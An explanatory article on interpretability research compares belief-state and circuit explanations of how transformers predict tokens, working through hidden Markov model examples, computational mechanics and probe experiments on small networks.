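# Belief States and Circuits as Explanations of Neural Network Behaviour

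## What a trained network does and two ways to explain it

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets by making repeated small corrections on example data. Engineers choose the procedure and the data but not the final weights, and in a large network nobody can tell by looking at the weights why the network produced one output rather than another. Interpretability is the field that tries to explain this. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term "mechanistic interpretability" for work that examines a network's internal computations as well as its inputs and outputs.

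Researchers in and around that field have developed two kinds of explanation. A predictive account describes a network by the probability distribution it tracks over the hidden causes of its input, and so over what comes next. A circuit account describes a network by its parts and what each one does. Most of the evidence for both comes from transformers, the type of network behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude.

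### How a transformer predicts the next token

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary. At every position, it estimates the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. To generate text, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again.

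Inside the model each token becomes a vector, that is, a list of numbers. An embedding step looks up a learned vector for the token, and this vector starts off the residual stream, the running vector at each position that every layer reads from and adds to. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel, since it does no processing of its own and all the layers communicate through it. It has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. If one leaves aside a rescaling step called layer normalisation, the stream at a given position after $L$ layers is a plain sum:

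$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{L} (a_k + m_k)$$

Here $h_0$ is the embedding, $a_k$ is what the attention heads of layer $k$ added, and $m_k$ is what that layer's MLP added.

Attention heads move information between positions. A head computes three shorter vectors from the residual stream at each position: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, then turns the resulting scores into weights that sum to one. It uses these weights to average the values, applies a final linear map, and adds the result to the residual stream at the current position. Elhage and colleagues stress that the queries and keys determine where the information comes from, while the values and final map separately determine what information the head moves. Some heads do little more than copy each token's identity one position forward.

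A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector at that position by a matrix to get a longer vector, typically four times as long, and applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry (the original transformer set negative entries to zero). It then multiplies the result by a second matrix to return it to the original size. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the residual stream into one score per vocabulary token, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

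A transformer with no layers can only embed the current token and unembed it again, so it can learn only which token tends to follow which. Elhage and colleagues give the example of "Barack", which "Obama" often follows. With one attention layer, the transformer can also learn how an earlier token, at any distance, changes the odds of what follows the current one. More elaborate patterns require more layers or MLPs.

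Training adjusts the weights to lower a single number, the next-token loss, also known as cross-entropy. For a text of $N$ predictions it is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log_2 p(x_{t+1} \mid x_1,\dots,x_t)$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came. With the logarithm in base 2 the unit is the bit. A token to which the model gave probability one half costs 1 bit, one at 90 per cent costs about 0.15 bits, and one at 1 per cent costs about 6.6. On average the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the true frequencies of the next token in each context. Hidden causes and working parts appear nowhere in the formula. If a network contains either, training produced it as a means to a lower loss.

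### A source with hidden states

We can check what a network has learned about the source of its data only if we know the source. Nobody can write down the process that generates ordinary text, so much of the research uses artificial sources, usually hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model moves at random between unseen states and emits a visible token at each move. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, introduce the idea with a very small example, the Zero-One-Random process, which repeatedly emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit.

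| Current state | Token emitted | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| S0 | 0, always | S1 |
| S1 | 1, always | SR |
| SR | 0 or 1, with equal probability | S0 |

A typical stretch of output is 0 1 1 0 1 0 0 1 0. The same information fits into one matrix per token. The entry of $T^{(x)}$ in row $i$ and column $j$ is the probability that the process, if it is in state $i$, emits token $x$ and moves to state $j$. With the states in the order S0, S1, SR:

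$$T^{(0)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \\ \tfrac12 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \qquad T^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \\ \tfrac12 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Generating this sequence takes almost no memory, because a machine that runs the process only needs to store which of the three states it is in. Predicting it is harder, because a predictor sees only the tokens, not the states. A reader who knows the rules perfectly but starts at a random point gives each state probability one third before seeing any tokens, so the chance that the next token is 0 is one half. If the reader then sees 0 followed by 1, that 0 cannot have been the random bit, because a fixed 0 always follows the random bit. The reader has therefore just seen the fixed pair, so the process must be in SR, and the chance of a 0 is again one half.

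The odds for the next token are the same after 0, 1 as they are before the first token. But after 0, 1 the reader knows that a coin flip comes next, followed by another 0 and another 1, which the reader could not know before the first token. This is why the predictive account uses a distribution over whole futures rather than just the odds for the next token.

The process also illustrates what training pushes a network to do. Zeros and ones are equally common in it, so a model that ignored all context would have an average loss of 1 bit per token. A transformer without layers, which uses only the current token, could reduce this to about 0.92 bits. A model that has identified its position in the cycle has zero loss on the two fixed tokens and a loss of 1 bit on the random one, an average of one third of a bit, and no model can do better over a long sequence. To get from 0.92 to 0.33, a network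 has to use earlier tokens. The two kinds of explanation describe how it uses them in different ways.

### Two claims about the same network

The predictive account explains a network's behaviour by the distribution over futures that it tracks, regardless of which parts compute that distribution. When the data come from a hidden Markov model, it is enough to track a probability distribution over the hidden states, because this fixes the probability of every continuation. This distribution is called the belief state, and a fixed rule updates it with each new token. On this account, the network gives even odds after 0, 1 because its belief state puts all the probability on SR.

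On the circuit account, the behaviour follows from particular parts doing particular jobs, so an explanation of the same even odds would have to name components. As a hypothetical example, a network could find its place in the Zero-One-Random process by using the fact that every cycle contains exactly one pair of equal neighbours, either 0 0 or 1 1. One attention head could mark such pairs, another could carry the position of the latest pair forward, and an MLP could convert the distance from that pair into a prediction. One would have to examine a given trained network to find out whether it works like this. A second network might compute identical probabilities differently, and it would then need a different circuit account, while the predictive account would cover both.

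The two claims can also be refuted in different ways. The predictive account is in doubt if the network's activations do not distinguish two contexts that lead to different belief states, or if changing the supposed encoding of the belief state leaves the output unchanged. A circuit account fails if the behaviour survives the removal of the parts that supposedly produce it, or if those parts cannot produce it on their own.

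In probability theory, a belief state is a list of probabilities that add up to one, such as (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) for the reader who has seen nothing yet. It involves no conviction and has nothing to do with the opinions a chatbot expresses. A network could carry a belief state about whether the current sentence falls inside a quotation without ever producing a statement about it.

### Probes, ablation, patching and steering

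Researchers test both kinds of claim with the same few tools. These tools all work on activations, the vectors a network computes while it processes an input.

A linear probe is a linear map that a researcher fits to read a chosen quantity from activations, such as the probability of each hidden state of the Zero-One-Random process. A probe that succeeds on fresh data shows that the information is present in an easily readable form, but not that the network uses it. Barez and colleagues point out that activations may contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer reads. They recommend simple probes because a flexible nonlinear probe can itself compute the quantity from unrelated signals. They also recommend control tasks, in which the researcher fits the same kind of probe to random labels to see how well it does when there is nothing to find.

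Ablation removes a part's contribution, usually by replacing its output with zeros or its average value. If performance drops sharply, the network depended on that part in that setting. If performance doesn't change, the result is harder to interpret, because large transformers often have several ways to produce the same output and another part may have compensated for the missing one.

Activation patching is more selective. The researcher runs the network on two inputs that differ in one respect, copies some activations from one run into the other, and measures how much the output changes. A large change shows that the copied activations carry a difference between the inputs that affects the output. It does not show how the network computed those activations, and the result can depend on which inputs, layers and positions the researcher chose to compare.

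Steering adds a chosen vector to the residual stream while the model runs. Barez and colleagues describe a refusal direction, which is the difference between a model's average activations on requests it refuses and on matched requests it answers. Moving the stream along this direction makes refusals more or less likely. This effect is good evidence that the direction has a causal influence on refusal, but weaker evidence about the mechanism, because the added vector may disturb several things at once or work through a pathway the model does not ordinarily use. A direction that works on one kind of input may also fail on another.

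Ablation, patching and steering are interventions, which deliberately change a network's activations or parts, whereas a probe only reads activations. This difference matters more for the predictive account because its evidence tends to start with a probe. Supporting a claim that the tracked distribution *produces* the behaviour also requires an intervention.

### Where the two programmes came from

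The circuits programme began with image recognition. In March 2020, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues opened a series of articles in the online journal *Distill* with *Zoom In*, which made three claims they called speculative: that networks contain understandable features, that the weights connect these features into circuits people can also understand, and that similar features and circuits appear in different networks. They defined a circuit as a "computational subgraph", a set of features and the weighted connections between them. Their main example came from InceptionV1, an image classifier with units that respond to curves at particular angles. The weights leading into such a unit from earlier, cruder curve detectors were strongly positive along the line of the curve, so the researchers could more or less read the method from the weights. To check their understanding, they used it to set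 the weights by hand, and the handmade detectors behaved much like the originals. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues extended the approach to language, starting with transformers that had at most two layers and no MLPs. They called the omission of MLPs a major weakness of their work. Later researchers have partly addressed it by replacing the MLPs with more readable approximations, but the resulting circuit may cover only part of what the original network does.

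The predictive account rests on older work in physics. Chaos theory had shown that even systems with exact laws can be impossible to predict far ahead. In 1989, James Crutchfield and Karl Young introduced computational mechanics to work out what the best possible prediction would require. Crutchfield (2011) states its basic rule in *Between order and chaos*: "do not distinguish histories that make the same predictions." Grouping all possible pasts by this rule preserves everything about the past that bears on the future. The physicist Paul Riechers told Filan, in *Adam Shai and Paul Riechers on Computational Mechanics*, that the name contrasts with statistical mechanics, which gives a static picture of how random a system is but not how it processes information over time. Riechers and the neuroscientist Adam Shai, who together founded the research organisation Simplex, saw that language models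 train on very nearly the problem the theory addresses, predicting future tokens from past ones as well as possible. However, the theory describes an ideal predictor, while a transformer is a finite network trained only to predict the next token.

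## Belief states and the argument that a good predictor must hold them

To write down the rule that updates a belief state, let the row vector $\eta$ hold the probability of each hidden state. When token $x$ arrives, the reader multiplies $\eta$ by the matrix for $x$ and rescales the result so that it adds up to one:

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\,\mathbf{1}}$$

Since $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, the denominator is the sum of the numerator's entries, which equals the probability the reader gave $x$ before seeing it. The rule combines Bayes' theorem with a state transition. States that were likely to emit $x$ gain weight, and that weight passes to the states that follow them. Shai and colleagues start from the stationary distribution, which is the share of time the process spends in each state in the long run. For the Zero-One-Random process, each state's share is one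 third.

### The Zero-One-Random process by hand

Suppose the first token is 1. The multiplication gives

$$(\tfrac13,\tfrac13,\tfrac13)\,T^{(1)} = (\tfrac16,\,0,\,\tfrac13)$$

and since these entries sum to one half, the new belief is (⅓, 0, ⅔) over S0, S1 and SR. SR is twice as likely as S0 because the fixed 1 always comes out as a 1, while the random bit does so only half the time.

If another 1 follows, the same step gives (⅓, 0, 0), which rescales to (1, 0, 0), so the process is certainly in S0. If a 0 follows, the result is (⅓, ⅓, 0), which rescales to (½, ½, 0). Either the 1 was fixed and the 0 was the random bit, which leaves the process in S0, or the 1 was the random bit and the 0 was fixed, which leaves it in S1. The next token then determines the state, since a 0 can only lead to S1 and a 1 can only lead to SR.

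A sequence that opens with 0 gives (⅓, ⅔, 0), and a 1 after that puts all the probability on SR. The starting belief and the beliefs after 1, 0 and after 0, 1 all give even odds for the next token. They part ways one token later:

| Tokens seen | Belief (S0, S1, SR) | Next two: 0 0 | 0 1 | 1 0 | 1 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) | ⅙ | ⅓ | ⅓ | ⅙ |
| 1, 0 | (½, ½, 0) | 0 | ½ | ¼ | ¼ |
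| 0, 1 | (0, 0, 1) | ½ | 0 | ½ | 0 |

The process has seven belief states: the starting belief; the beliefs after 0, after 1, and after 1 then 0; and the three certainties. These seven are the hidden states of another hidden Markov model, called the mixed-state presentation in computational mechanics. Each token moves the reader from one belief to the next, and the denominator of the update rule gives the probability of each move. The beliefs can be plotted in a triangle, with the three certainties at the corners, the starting belief at the centre, and the other three on the edges. This arrangement is the belief geometry of the process.

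An observer of this process needs at most three tokens to reach a corner, and always knows the current state afterwards. *What Is a Pattern in Statistical Mechanics?* (2026) describes such synchronisation as an observer becoming certain of the current state even though the process remains partly random. For example, an observer who knows that the process is in SR still cannot predict the coin flip.

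### Causal states

A belief state refers to hidden states. Computational mechanics reaches nearly the same object from the tokens alone, by its basic rule of grouping pasts that make the same predictions. Written out for two pasts $u$ and $v$ and every possible future, the rule is:

$$u \sim v \iff P(\text{future}\mid u) = P(\text{future}\mid v)$$

Each class of equivalent pasts is a causal state. The causal states, together with the probability of each token and move between them, make up the ε-machine (epsilon-machine) of the process. Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, describe building the classes in stages. They first group all pasts that give the same probabilities for the next token, then split each group wherever its members give different probabilities for the next two tokens, then the next three, and so on. The contexts "1, 0" and "0, 1" would share a group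 at the first stage and separate at the second.

Shalizi and Crutchfield proved that the causal states predict as well as the entire past. They also proved that any set of states that predicts this well either matches the causal states or subdivides them, so the causal states need the least memory. They measure memory by the entropy of the states. The Zero-One-Random process has three equally common states, so this entropy is $\log_2 3$, or about 1.58 bits.

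An ε-machine also has a property that *Taxonomy of Prediction* (2025) calls unifilarity, which means that the current causal state and the next token together determine the next causal state, even though the token may be random. This holds because two pasts in the same causal state imply the same probability for every future, including every future that begins with a 0, so they still imply the same probabilities after a 0 arrives.

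Only the three certainties are recurrent in the Zero-One-Random process, meaning that the reader keeps returning to them. The other four beliefs are transient and occur only near the start. Shalizi, Shalizi and Crutchfield, in *An Algorithm for Pattern Discovery in Time Series*, prune transient states from their results because they regard the recurrent ones as the real structure of the process. A language model needs the transient beliefs, because it starts each new text without context and has to predict the first tokens from them.

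### More states to predict than to generate

The Zero-One-Random process can be generated with three states, but an ideal reader needs seven belief states to predict it. The gap can be far wider, as it is for a source with two hidden states, X and Y. From X, the source always emits 0, then stays in X or moves to Y with equal probability. From Y, it either emits 0 and stays or emits 1 and moves to X, with equal probability.

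A 1 shows that this source is now in X. Every 0 after that makes Y more likely, and after $n$ zeros the update rule gives Y a probability of $n/(n+1)$, which runs ½, ⅔, ¾ and so on. The chance that the next token is a 1 is half that probability, so each of these beliefs gives a different prediction. An optimal predictor therefore needs infinitely many states to count the zeros without limit, even though the source has only two.

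But this generator is not unifilar, which means that someone who knows it was in X and emitted 0 still does not know which state it moved to next. Shai and colleagues trace the fractal belief geometries in their work to generators of this kind. One source they tested has three hidden states and infinitely many belief states, while another has five hidden states and 36 belief states. They conclude that a network trained on such data must infer the source's rules over the whole of training and the source's current state afresh in every text.

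### The argument in five steps

The case for the predictive account runs as follows.

1. Training pushes a network towards the best possible next-token prediction.
2. Predicting optimally at every step requires keeping every difference between pasts that changes the future.
3. The network's internal state must therefore encode the belief state.
4. It does so linearly, so that a linear probe can read the belief state.
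5. The encoded belief state explains the network's predictions.

Shai and colleagues argue for the first three steps from theory and present linear encoding as an experimental finding. They do not claim to have tested whether the network updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule.

The second step needs a proof, since training scores a network only on the next token. Shalizi and colleagues give one for any predictor that carries a memory state $r$ forward and updates it using nothing but the new token. Suppose that its next-token probabilities are always right. The probability of any two tokens is then a product of two next-token predictions,

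$$P(x_1 x_2 \mid r) = P(x_1 \mid r)\; P(x_2 \mid f(r, x_1))$$

where $f(r, x_1)$ is the memory state after $x_1$. The same holds for three tokens or three hundred. A single $r$ therefore fixes the probability of every future, and two pasts with different futures cannot share it.

Suppose a predictor ignored this on the Zero-One-Random process and stored the same thing after 1, 0 as after 0, 1, because the next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1 after either. If a 0 arrives, its memory is the same in both cases. But after 1, 0, 0 the next token must be 1, and after 0, 1, 0 it must be 0. Both contexts are equally common at the start of a sequence, so the predictor can do no better than even odds, and it incurs one bit of loss on a token that an ideal predictor would predict with certainty.

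In *Blind Construction of Optimal Nonlinear Recursive Predictors for Discrete Sequences*, Shalizi and Shalizi (2014) trace the result to the 2001 journal version of *Computational Mechanics*. Shai and colleagues cite Corollary 2 of that version for the same result and apply it to recurrent neural networks, which read one token at a time and carry a vector from each step to the next. In the 1999 text, Corollary 2 is a different result, a lower bound on how much a good predictor must store.

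Even for an optimal recurrent network, the proof shows only that the network's vector must differ wherever the causal states differ. The vector may also differ where the causal states are the same, and the proof doesn't constrain how the vector encodes them.

### Trained networks are not optimal

Shai and colleagues acknowledge that trained networks fall short of the theory's ideal predictor. How much this matters depends on how much each distinction between histories improves prediction. In the source with states X and Y, the chance of a 1 is about 0.476 after twenty zeros and 0.477 after twenty-one. A network that treated all long runs of zeros alike would predict almost as well, so training would do little to make it distinguish them.

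Training does not reward a transformer for representing some of the distinctions between causal states. Shalizi and Crutchfield remark that causal states are the most compact choice only for predicting futures of every length, and that if only the next few tokens matter, a coarser set of states predicts them just as well with less memory. Transformers train on windows of fixed length. Near the end of a window few predictions remain, and at the last position only one does, so training never rewards the model at that position for representing more than the next-token probabilities.

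*Prediction Processes; Markovian (and Conceivably Causal) Representations of Stochastic Processes* (2016), a set of notes by Cosma Shalizi, relates causal states to the information bottleneck of Tishby, Pereira and Bialek. The bottleneck method penalizes the information a summary keeps about the past and looks for the summary that predicts best under that penalty. As the penalty falls to zero, the method recovers the full causal states. With a larger penalty, it merges pasts whose futures are nearly alike. This suggests that a trained network should hold a blurred version of the belief geometry that keeps the distinctions most important for prediction. That is more realistic than expecting the exact geometry, but it is also harder to refute, because a researcher can blame almost any missing distinction on limited capacity or training. For a firm test, researchers would have to specify beforehand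 which distinctions should survive.

### A transformer can look back

The proof assumes that a predictor can use only its memory state. A transformer's attention heads can also read from every earlier position in the window, so its memory in effect includes the context, which distinguishes all pasts without any computation.

The even process, an example from Shalizi and Shalizi, shows the difference. In its first state, it either emits A and stays there or emits B and moves to the second state, with equal probability. In the second state, it always emits B and returns to the first. Bs therefore come in runs of even length, and a reader who has seen an odd number of Bs since the last A knows that another B must follow. No fixed number of recent tokens is always enough to predict this process. A recurrent network has to carry forward whether the number of Bs since the last A is odd or even.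 A transformer could do without a running count, because one attention head could find the last A and an MLP could check whether its distance is odd or even.

In the even process, the transformer still needs the result at that position because the next-token probabilities depend on it. After 1, 0 in the Zero-One-Random process, it doesn't need the result yet. It could give 0 and 1 equal probability, store nothing further, and use the raw tokens to work out its next prediction once another token arrives.

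So the proof does not carry over, and Shai and colleagues say that the implication for transformers is "much less obvious". They hypothesize that an optimal transformer will hold everything relevant to the whole future somewhere across the layers of the residual stream at each position. One reason to expect this is that attention heads at later positions read what the model computed at earlier ones, and training adjusts those earlier computations partly to improve later predictions. If a distinction will matter soon, computing it once and storing it may take less computation than working it out again at every later token. But this argument depends on efficiency, so the answer may differ between networks and between data sources.

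### One process, many generators

The third step refers to *the* belief state, but more than one set of hidden states can produce the same data. Computational mechanics distinguishes a process, which is a probability distribution over endless token sequences, from a presentation, which is a particular hidden Markov model that produces it. Shai and colleagues note that every process has infinitely many presentations.

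A belief state over an arbitrary generator can contain information that no predictor needs. The simplest example is a fair coin. One hidden state can generate its flips, but so can two that alternate after each flip and each emit a fair bit. Someone who knew which of the two came first could track the current state for ever without improving a single prediction, so training would not favour a network that did so.

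The difficulty is greater when the origin of the data is unknown. Shai and colleagues point out that for any collection of token sequences, some hidden Markov model can generate it, provided the model may have infinitely many states and statistics that change over time. The hidden state could even be the whole text so far. The reader would then always know the state, and the belief state would just be the context. Unless someone specifies a generator, or at least limits the candidates, the claim that a network tracks beliefs about the hidden states of the data's source rules out very little.

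They answer that the choice of generator doesn't ultimately matter, because every process has one canonical description in terms of the probabilities it gives to all future sequences. They expect networks to learn the belief geometry of a minimal generator that matches this description. *Synchronization and Control in Intrinsic and Designed Computation* (2010), which compares competing models of the same process, supports part of this by showing that the ε-machine stores the least information of all models that predict optimally. But the ε-machine is unique only as the minimal predictor. A generator can be smaller, as the source with states X and Y shows.

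An algorithm by Shalizi and colleagues can also find causal states without specifying a generator. It starts with a single state, on the assumption that the past is irrelevant. It then examines longer and longer histories and splits off a new state whenever a statistical test shows that a history changes the odds of the next token. Finally, it splits states further until the current state and the next token determine the next state. The resulting states should then predict the entire future, by the result about next tokens and whole futures. Shalizi and Shalizi report that the algorithm recovered the correct states of the even process from simulated data.

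This is infeasible for language. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion three-token histories, and the number of histories the algorithm may have to examine grows exponentially with their length.

### States defined by their predictions

Another way to avoid choosing a generator is to define the state without hidden states. Littman, Sutton and Singh introduced the predictive state representation, in which the state is a list of probabilities for a few future sequences. These sequences must be chosen so that the probability of any other future can be calculated from the list.

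For the Zero-One-Random process two numbers are enough: the probability $a$ that the next token is 0, and the probability $b$ that the next two are both 0. Before the first token they are ½ and ⅙; after 1, 0 they are ½ and 0; after 0, 1 they are ½ and ½. They update by a rule that mentions no hidden state:

$$\text{after a 0:}\quad a' = \frac{b}{a}, \quad b' = 0$$

$$\text{after a 1:}\quad a' = \frac{1-a+b}{2(1-a)}, \quad b' = \frac{1-a-b}{2(1-a)}$$

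After a 0, $b'$ is zero because the process never produces three zeros in a row. We can recover the old belief state from $a$ and $b$, since SR has probability $2b$, S0 has $a-b$, and S1 has the rest. The belief state and the list of predictions therefore contain the same information in different coordinates.

Generalised hidden Markov models take this freedom further. They keep the token matrices and the update rule but allow negative entries, so the state vector no longer has to be a probability distribution. The probabilities for token sequences only have to lie between zero and one and add up correctly. Some processes have a finite description of this kind even though no ordinary hidden Markov model with finitely many states can generate them. *Prediction Processes* treats predictive state representations, and Jaeger's closely related observable operator models, as equivalent to the causal-state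 construction, and counts at least six independent inventions of the idea. The oldest is the philosopher Wesley Salmon's account of statistical explanation from the 1960s.

On this view, much of the non-uniqueness is harmless. All generalised models of a process with the fewest possible dimensions differ only by a linear change of coordinates, so a linear probe that can recover the belief state in one model's coordinates can also recover it in any other's. "The network linearly encodes the belief state" then means that a linear map can extract enough from its activations to determine the probability of every future, whichever minimal model the researcher uses.

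A belief state made only of predictions does not include the hidden causes of the data. Finding one inside a network supports only the claim that the network keeps the information that is useful for prediction. People often take it as evidence for the stronger claim that the network models the world behind its data. Where the hidden states are real things, such as the speaker of a sentence, it takes further evidence to show that the network represents them and not just their effects on the text.

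### Whether the encoding has to be linear

Nothing so far implies the fourth step. Shai and colleagues report a counterexample, a transformer whose weights Rick Goldstein set by hand for a research sprint in June 2024. The transformer perfectly predicts the Random-Random-XOR process, which emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. But its activations do not represent the belief geometry linearly.

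For example, a network could store the two random bits as separate entries. This is enough information to predict the third bit, which depends on whether the first two differ, but no linear function of the entries can compute that. An MLP could compute it when the network needs it, but a linear probe applied earlier would fail even though the information was there.

The output stage gives no special reason to expect a linear code either. The probability of the next token is a linear function of the belief state, but a transformer's final layer must output logits, which correspond to log probabilities. A network might just as well store the logarithms of its beliefs. Whether the encoding is linear is therefore an empirical question, and a positive result is more informative than if theory had guaranteed it.

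The residual stream may also be too small to hold the full belief. A linear encoding of a belief over $n$ states needs $n-1$ independent directions if the beliefs vary along all $n-1$ dimensions. Shai and colleagues point out that board games and natural language would require more directions than the stream has, so a network would have to compress the belief. Their framework does not yet predict which parts the network would keep.

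A different objection came up on the forum where Shai and colleagues first posted their findings. They had trained a transformer on the three-state source whose belief states form a fractal, and had found the fractal in its activations. One reader commented that any roughly Bayesian system that tracks the hidden state would produce such a shape, so finding it meant only that the network represented the state probabilities linearly. Another reader called the fractal largely an artefact of how the data were displayed.

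The reply to the charge of an artefact was that a linear map takes the activations straight to the fractal, with no other processing. The researchers had picked this source because theory predicts such an intricate shape for it, which gave the prediction a good chance of failing. The reader who had called the fractal an artefact withdrew the comment. The milder objection is correct but incomplete. The fractal follows from the source and Bayes' rule, so its beauty adds no evidence beyond the fact that a linear map can read the beliefs. But that fact is what the fourth step asserts, and Goldstein's network shows that a good predictor can lack linearly readable beliefs.

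### From encoding to explanation

The last step moves from what a network contains to why it behaves as it does. The word "causal" in "causal state" can mislead here. *Prediction Processes* stresses that the construction concerns which futures tend to follow which pasts, not what would happen if someone intervened. Shalizi and Shalizi also leave open whether these states are causes in the strong sense. Even if causal states are causes, they are states of the data source, not of the network.

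Good predictions do not show that a network uses an encoded belief, since an optimal predictor that recomputed everything from the raw tokens would give the same probabilities. To test whether the network uses the belief, a researcher would have to replace it with another, leave the tokens unchanged, and check whether the predictions for the next token and later ones change in the way the update rule implies.

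## Tests of predicted belief geometry in small networks

Theory does not settle whether a trained transformer encodes belief states in a form that a linear probe can read. Shai and colleagues tested this in 2024 by training small transformers on artificial sources, calculating the belief state for every possible context, and looking for the same geometry in the activations. Other researchers have since repeated the test with different sources, different architectures and much longer training. Some of their controls affect how strong the original evidence is.

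### The Mess3 process

The main source in the 2024 experiments was the Mess3 process, which has three hidden states and three tokens, A, B and C. At each step it stays in its current state with probability $1-2x$ or moves to either of the others with probability $x$ each. The state it arrives in then emits its own token with probability $\alpha$ and each of the other two tokens with probability $(1-\alpha)/2$. Shai and colleagues set $x$ to 0.05 and $\alpha$ to 0.85, so the process keeps its state nine times out of ten and the token matches the state 85 per cent of the time. For token A this gives

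$$T^{(A)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0.05 & 0.05 \\ 0.05 & 0.9 & 0.05 \\ 0.05 & 0.05 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0.85 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.075 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0.075 \end{pmatrix}$$

where the first matrix holds the chances of moving between states and the second holds the chance that each state emits an A on arrival. The top left entry of the product is 0.9 × 0.85, or 0.765, the chance of staying in the A-state and emitting an A. The update rule then produces these beliefs and predictions:

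| Tokens seen | Belief (A-state, B-state, C-state) | Next A | Next B | Next C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | (0.333, 0.333, 0.333) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| A | (0.850, 0.075, 0.075) | 0.67 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| A, A | (0.975, 0.013, 0.013) | 0.76 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| A, B | (0.355, 0.593, 0.052) | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.15 |

The reader never becomes certain of the current state, because every state can emit every token. Each of the three tokens maps the triangle of possible beliefs into a smaller triangle that reaches towards one corner. Applying these maps repeatedly produces a fractal, a pattern whose parts resemble the whole at ever smaller scales.

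Shai and colleagues used a transformer with four layers, one attention head per layer, a residual stream of 64 entries and a window of ten tokens. They trained it for a million steps on fresh batches of 64 sequences, using only the next-token loss, so the training data never included the hidden states or the beliefs. They then recorded the residual stream after the last layer for every possible input and fitted a linear probe,

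$$\hat b = W a + c$$

where $a$ is the vector of 64 activations, $\hat b$ is the estimated belief, and $W$ and $c$ are the numbers that the regression adjusts to minimise the squared error. The estimated beliefs closely reproduced the fractal, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004.

### Whether training produced the fractal

A regression with 64 inputs has some freedom to fit patterns that aren't there. To measure this freedom, Shai and colleagues shuffled the beliefs among the contexts, which kept the fractal as a target but broke its link to the activations. The probe then put every point at the centre of the triangle, the best guess when the activations contain no information about the target. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) applies the same check to larger models, because a good score on held-out data does not by itself rule out a linear map flexible enough to fit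 any target. The Mess3 probe had little room to fit an arbitrary target, since it has 195 adjustable numbers and has to fit more than 88,000 contexts.

In another control, Shai and colleagues fitted the probe on a random 20 per cent of the data and tested it on the other 80 per cent, where the error was about the same. They also fitted probes at several points during training. The fractal emerged gradually, and the probe's error fell along with the next-token loss.

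But the belief might be so easy to work out from the last few tokens that almost any network that retains them would pass. Neither the held-out test nor shuffling can exclude this, because the tokens are also available in the held-out contexts, and shuffling breaks the beliefs' link to the tokens as well as their link to the activations.

Abdullah X (2026), in *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, trained two-layer transformers on hidden Markov models with four states and six tokens, varying how clearly the tokens reveal the state. Probes recovered the beliefs well, with an R-squared between 0.78 and 0.93. (R-squared is the share of the variation that a fit accounts for, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.) However, probes on the same transformers before training did almost as well, and a probe on the last four raw tokens did as well or better. For the sources of medium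 clarity, the error, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence (zero when two distributions are identical), was 0.025 with trained activations, 0.025 with untrained ones and 0.011 with the raw tokens.

Mess3 seems to be a harder target. Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, repeated the regression on randomly initialised networks and got much larger errors than after training. One likely reason is that a Mess3 state lasts ten steps on average, far longer than the states in X's sources, so an ideal reader must combine evidence from more tokens. X also stopped training once the loss neared the optimum. Even so, a high probe score alone is weak evidence of learning, and the 2024 controls did not include a probe on the raw tokens.

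### Random-Random-XOR

Mess3 has another weakness as a test of the predictive account. If $b_A$ is the probability of the A-state, then the probability that the next token is A works out as

$$p(\text{next token is A}) = 0.114 + 0.659\,b_A$$

and the same formula holds for B and C. The next-token probabilities therefore form a copy of the belief triangle at about two thirds of its size, fractal included. Any network that gets these probabilities right has all the information in the belief state, even if it tracks nothing beyond the next token. The linear form of the encoding is still a real finding, since the output stage needs logarithms of the probabilities. But Mess3 cannot show whether a network represents the rest of the future.

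A test on the Random-Random-XOR process can distinguish a network that tracks belief states from one that tracks only the odds for the next token. Every third bit of the process records whether the two random bits before it differ, which gives it five hidden states: one before the first bit, two after it (for a 0 or a 1), and two after the second bit (for a match or a difference). An observer who knows the process is in one of the first three states should give even odds for the next bit, but which of the three it is affects the predictions for later bits. A network could merge these three states if it tracked only next-token odds, but it has to keep them apart to track belief states.

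Shortcuts based on the raw tokens are also less useful here, because any two tokens in the sequence are uncorrelated and a linear probe cannot compute the third bit from the first two.

The 36 belief states of this process lie in a four-dimensional simplex. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer of the same design as before and found the predicted arrangement of these points when they joined the activations of all the layers into one vector and fitted the probe to that. They did not find it in any single layer, including the final one.

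They then measured the distance between every pair of belief states in the network's representation. The true distances between belief states predicted these measurements with an R-squared of 0.95, compared with only 0.31 for distances between the corresponding next-token predictions. For Mess3, both matched closely, as they should when the two sets of distances are proportional. The Random-Random-XOR result is therefore the better evidence that next-token training leads a network to represent more than the next token.

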